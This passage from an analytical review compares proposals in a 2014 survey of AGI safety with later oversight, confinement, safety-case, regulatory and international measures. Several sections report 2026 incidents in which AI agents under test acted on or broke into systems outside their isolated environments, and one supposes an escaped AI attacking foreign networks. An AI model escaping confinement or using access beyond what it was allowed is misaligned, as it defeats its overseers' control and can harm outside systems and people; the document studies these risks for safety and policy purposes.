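All three of these debate papers credit Irving and his co-authors with the method, as does *Confirmation bias* (2025), another study of oversight. Hubinger's overview drew on the same proposal, so it and this research have a common source. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the mathematics study, knew the overview but could have learned about debate from its inventors. The judging panels resemble the mutually policing AGIs proposed in 2014, but Carro and colleagues took the idea from research on the wisdom of crowds and from more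 recent work on debate.

### Confinement and safety cases

Developers now routinely test capable models in isolated environments. In 2026, several developers, including OpenAI, reported that agents had acted on systems outside these environments.

Developers could have adopted this practice without a catalogue suggesting it. Yampolskiy had based his own account of AGI confinement on older computer security research into how to stop a program from leaking information. No record links the developers' test environments to the survey, so the resemblance does not show that the survey influenced them.

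The survey recommended confinement as a first line of defence, but in the 2026 incidents it failed before anyone had built a superintelligence. The incidents don't establish how often confinement fails, because developers have little reason to announce tests in which it worked. Confinement that sometimes fails can still be worth having, provided there is a second line of defence.

Two of the survey's remarks help explain why present systems are difficult to confine. First, confinement is much less reliable when developers add it to a system not designed for it, such as a general-purpose language model. Second, an AGI that did not know people existed would be less likely to manipulate them, although it would also be less useful. That precaution is impossible for models trained on human writing.

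In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was responding by restricting network access and permissions, and strengthening isolation, across its research systems. The company also held back its largest planned training run. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a system can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone. Mandatory rules go further than the survey's suggestion of cheap, ready-made confinement software, which developers would have been free to ignore.

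One way to hold developers to such a standard is to require a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. For a confined model, the developer would have to state what the model could reach, how quickly monitors would notice if it reached anything else, and the evidence for each claim. An outsider could then challenge the weakest claim instead of having to accept that the model was "in a sandbox".

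However, the definition refers to deployment, and the model in eWeek's report was unreleased and still in internal tests. A safety case written only for release would have come too late. The safety case would also have to cover training and testing, when the developer knows least about what the model can do.

Oversight by other AI systems could supply part of the argument. In 2025, Marie Buhl and others sketched a safety case in which training by debate helps to make a system honest. Elasky and colleagues point out that this depends on debate giving a trustworthy reward. It also depends on assumptions about how training turns out and whether a debater can win with arguments too tangled for the judge to follow. The mathematics experiment supports the assumption that the reward is trustworthy, but only in one subject and with a word limit.

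The incidents also fit the survey's warning about false security, but they don't confirm it. OpenAI's decision to tighten its controls implies that the earlier ones were inadequate, but haste or underestimating the model could explain that just as well as complacency. Supporting the survey's explanation would require evidence that developers took fewer other precautions because they trusted the isolation. A safety case could have a similar effect if regulators treated a complete document as proof that the system was safe.

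## 2018 to 2026: societal proposals in practice

A safety case is only useful if someone has the authority to reject it. The technical agendas of 2014 to 2017 mostly left questions of authority to other people. Two later works addressed them. One lists research questions about governance, and the other catalogues ways to make every AGI project in the world safe.

### Dafoe's agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked which norms, policies and institutions would help humanity develop advanced AI safely. He divided the subject into three parts. Research on the technical landscape estimates what AI will be able to do and when, and whether outsiders could tell that a system is safe. Research on AI politics studies how companies, governments and publics compete. Research on ideal governance considers what they would build if they could cooperate.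 He compared this to planning a city, which requires knowing the strength and price of steel, what residents and developers want, and what a good city would look like. His slides, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), add a fourth part, policy, which turns long-term goals into near-term action. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review, also starts with the technical landscape.

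His list of dangers is wider than the one in the 2014 survey. It includes misaligned superhuman systems, but also war between great powers, dictatorships that AI makes almost impossible to overthrow, and competition so intense that everyone must give up what they value to keep up.

Most of the agenda consists of questions, but its section on avoiding an AI race describes four kinds of international agency. The weakest would only set safety standards, which Dafoe considers feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger one, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions. A third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the technology and hold a monopoly on it, as some American planners proposed for nuclear materials in 1946.

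He expected states to cooperate more readily if they could check compliance quickly and if a state that cheated would need a long "breakout time" to gain a decisive advantage. If a country that secretly broke a treaty needed twelve months to build a dominant system, and inspectors noticed after three, other countries would have nine months to respond. If it needed only two, they would find out too late. He thought AI compared badly with other fields on both points, but hoped that technical research could improve them.

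The agenda is only loosely connected to the catalogues. It cites the 2018 review in a footnote on AI safety, together with *Concrete Problems* and two other works. For other overviews of governance, it recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's website. In the acknowledgements, Dafoe thanks Bostrom, Carl Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser. The 2014 survey had catalogued ideas by Bostrom and Shulman, and Muehlhauser had co-written its first draft. The agenda and the survey therefore have common sources, since Dafoe could get these three people's ideas from them directly.

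### Solutions that cover every project

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sorted proposals by how much of the world they cover. A local solution makes one AI safe, as confinement or value learning might. A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. The paper calls most of the 2014 survey's proposals local. The survey's table supports this, because 22 of its 34 entries are external or internal constraints, and most of those apply to one system at a time. The survey had said that a full answer must cover nearly all AGIs, but it didn't sort proposals by this requirement.

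| Group | How it would work | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A ban, a shortage of some necessary input, or deliberate delay | Only something like a world government could enforce it |
| One AI | The first superintelligence stops anyone from building another | Stopping a foreign project could be an act of war |
| Many AIs | AIs police one another, as an immune system controls cancerous cells | They might fight, or one might come to dominate |
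| Humans inside AI | People become part of the system through implants or uploading | A stronger AI might arise that no longer needs them |

The objection to "One AI" applies even before anyone builds it, because a country that learned of a rival's plan for an AI that would shut down all foreign projects might attack first. Turchin and colleagues also reject "No AI", because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and because the pressure to build AI is intense. They prefer local solutions that could spread safely, such as Drexler's collection of specialised tools, or safety services that companies could sell much as they sell antivirus software. They concede that a tool for giving an AI any chosen goal would work equally well for a customer whose goal is dangerous.

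Their test is useful, but too strict as a measure of success. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If nine projects adopt a measure that cuts their risk to 1 per cent and the tenth refuses, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.9, or about 18 per cent. The measure removes most of the danger even though one project refuses it. That project accounts for most of the remaining risk, and more holdouts would increase it.

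The paper cites the 2014 survey for many of its restrictive solutions, so the survey influenced that part of the paper. However, the paper is also a catalogue, and neither document made policy.

The next table compares the survey's societal proposals with what governments and companies later did or considered. No known record connects these later measures with a catalogue, so the matches are only resemblances.

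| 2014 proposal | Nearest later development | Better-documented origin |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Audits and outside evaluators | Company auditing |
| Regulation | The EU's AI Act | European product-safety law |
| Restricting hardware | Chip export controls | Military rivalry with China |
| Outlawing AGI | Calls for a pause or prohibition | The Asilomar AI Principles |
| International surveillance | Research on verifying AI agreements | Nuclear arms control |
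| Encouraging safety research | Public institutes and private grants | Meetings and campaigns from 2015 onwards |
| Enhancing people | Brain implants | Medical research |

Human enhancement has advanced least towards the purpose for which it was proposed in 2014. Neuralink, whose technology Turchin and colleagues mention, first implanted its brain implant in a person in January 2024. Such devices can help paralysed people control a computer, but they do not let anyone think at the speed of an AGI.

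### Review boards and audits

The review boards proposed in 2014 would have examined research before it went ahead. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival. The United States has no such board for AI. California's legislature came closer to compulsory checks in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required independent annual audits of the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

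Companies have since promised more than these laws require. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls and external auditors. Anthropic also committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The accord is voluntary, so a company can withdraw. Auditors also don't have the power to stop a project, which Posner's board would have had.

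Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that developers who regard the rules as an annoyance and the fears as exaggerated may follow only the letter of the rules, which is a problem for both boards and auditors. An evaluator working inside a company could notice this more easily than one who reads its reports, but would depend on the company for access. Auditors of company accounts have long faced a similar conflict, and the accord's references to controls and auditors draw more on that practice than on the university ethics boards on which Yampolskiy modelled his proposal.

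### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has gone furthest in turning the survey's general call for regulation into law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

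The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so it does not depend on a clear line between AGI and narrower AI. The survey had considered the lack of such a line an obstacle to regulation. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of words or word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion such values on 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but using twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

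A threshold like this is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the danger. A better training method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. Newsom similarly objected that SB 1047 singled out expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption, however, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

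Sotala and Yampolskiy also expected that rules for AI applications would probably not extend to basic research on AGI. They were partly right, because the Act covers general-purpose models as well as applications but largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. It may therefore come too late for an unreleased model like the one in eWeek's report. It also fails the test for a global solution, although it binds foreign companies that sell in Europe.

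The Act grew out of European product-safety law. The Commission's 2021 proposal focused on uses of AI, such as recruitment and policing. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, with more urgency after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

This fits a suggestion by Goertzel and Pitt, reported in the survey, that regulation might need an "AGI Sputnik", a technical achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to the public. The Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Americans in 1957. Dafoe also wrote about "AI Sputnik" moments and thought AlphaGo came closest, though mostly for people in countries where Go is popular. He credits nobody for the comparison, which is an obvious one for anybody writing about technological races. Goertzel and Pitt also warned that human-level AGI might follow such a moment before governments could negotiate a treaty,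 and this warning remains relevant.

### Limits on chips

The 2014 survey dismissed limits on hardware, along with bans, as not viable. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Governments can therefore limit hardware that has many uses, at least for a time and against a particular rival.

But the controls have a different purpose from Berglas's proposal, so they don't refute the survey's verdict. Berglas wanted to stop everyone from building computers powerful enough for AGI. The US government said it wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for military modernisation and human rights abuses. The controls didn't limit how many chips American companies could buy.

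Whether such controls make an AI catastrophe less likely depends on how they affect the race. Dafoe thought it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, since a team with rivals close behind has less time for caution. If so, keeping chips from the second-placed country could help. But the controls could also persuade that country that it is in a race and must build its own chip industry, which would make both sides less willing to cooperate later.

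Supporters of hardware limits have developed the safety argument separately. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others, argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can withhold physical chips, and a few companies dominate chip production. Gwern Branwen had made a similar point about chip factories before 2014. Turchin and colleagues estimated that there were about 200 such factories worldwide, but warned that closing them might be too late because the world might already have enough computers for AGI.

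### Bans and pauses

Few of the writers covered by the 2014 survey supported giving up AGI altogether. Ray Kurzweil favoured what he called fine-grained relinquishment, which means banning particular dangerous lines of work while general research continues. Later campaigns have asked for something between these two positions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute released another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

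The 2023 letter quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, so its documented source is a list of commitments from a conference the institute held in 2017, not one of the catalogues. Turchin and colleagues had hoped that the same principles might become a basis for international law.

Companies have found it difficult to promise a pause in advance. Anthropic had pledged to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge, and its new policy does not commit it to pausing when it has no significant lead over its competitors. James Miller had described this reasoning in the 2014 survey. Each developer may conclude that if it does not take a risk, another will take it first, so risk-taking increases with the number of developers. Unlike one company's promise, a law that bound all developers would change that calculation.

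Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses resemble Kurzweil's idea more than a ban, because they covered particular kinds of training. The incidents are enough to explain them. The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks without losing its place in the market, but they are weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year.

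### Agreements between states

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. On 10 November, discussing the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, but warned that their interests would not always coincide. By then the countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

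This is less than even the weakest of the four agencies in Dafoe's agenda, because an exchange of good practice does not create a common standard. There is also nothing to verify yet. A warning channel depends on each government admitting that something has gone wrong, which it may be reluctant to do if the incident reveals a secret project. The channel could still prevent the misunderstanding that Bessent mentioned. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call might persuade the Chinese government that the attack was not deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

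A treaty that limited training would need inspections. Shulman had suggested machine inspectors that could see everything and report only violations. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that relies less on trusting an intelligent inspector. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would sample chips and check that the records accounted for their snapshots. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden project and inspectors checked 300 at random, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of those chips.

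The method cannot detect chips that the inspectors don't know about, so it also requires a record of who owns the chips. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy were more optimistic about detection than many of their sources. They noted that advanced research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect, whereas several writers had said that AGI would be much easier to hide than nuclear weapons. The size of today's data centres supports Sotala and Yampolskiy's view, as long as training the most capable models requires such buildings.

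### The case against restrictions

The survey linked doing nothing to beliefs such as the view that AGI is remote or harmless. President Trump has given a different reason for resisting restrictions. The Straits Times reports that when he and President Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Someone can hold this view and still believe that AGI is near and dangerous.

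The survey discussed the point as an obstacle to regulation, noting that if one country limited its AGI research, others might have a reason to speed up theirs. This is a serious objection to limits that one country adopts alone, but a much weaker one to limits that rivals accept together and can verify. Trump's own government is discussing testing practices with its main rival.

Still others reject restrictions because they expect less danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. They fear that concentrating AI would create a single point of failure. The survey cites Joanna Bryson for a similar view, that AGI would be no more dangerous than other technologies.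 Building resilience still takes money and planning, for example to defend against cyberattacks.

### Paying for safety research

John McGinnis wanted governments to fund safety research instead of regulating AI, and some governments now do both. In 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. The institute tests models and studies their risks. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with £15 million.

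Private funding began earlier. In January 2015, shortly after a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. These amounts cover different periods and kinds of work, so they can't be meaningfully added. They do show that governments and large donors had become willing to pay for safety research, which was hardly true when the survey was written.

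The survey also describes Shane Legg's proposal for distributing such money. A fund would back promising teams, as a venture capitalist does, and stop funding any that failed to make significant progress towards safe AGI. That approach suits engineering better than early research, where slow progress can be hard to tell from failure. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which now funds safety research itself.

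One connection between the survey and later funding is Muehlhauser, who went on to direct grants for AI governance at Open Philanthropy. He certainly knew what the survey contained, but he had also run MIRI and talked to many of the people whose proposals it listed, so his career doesn't show that he made any funding decision because of the survey.
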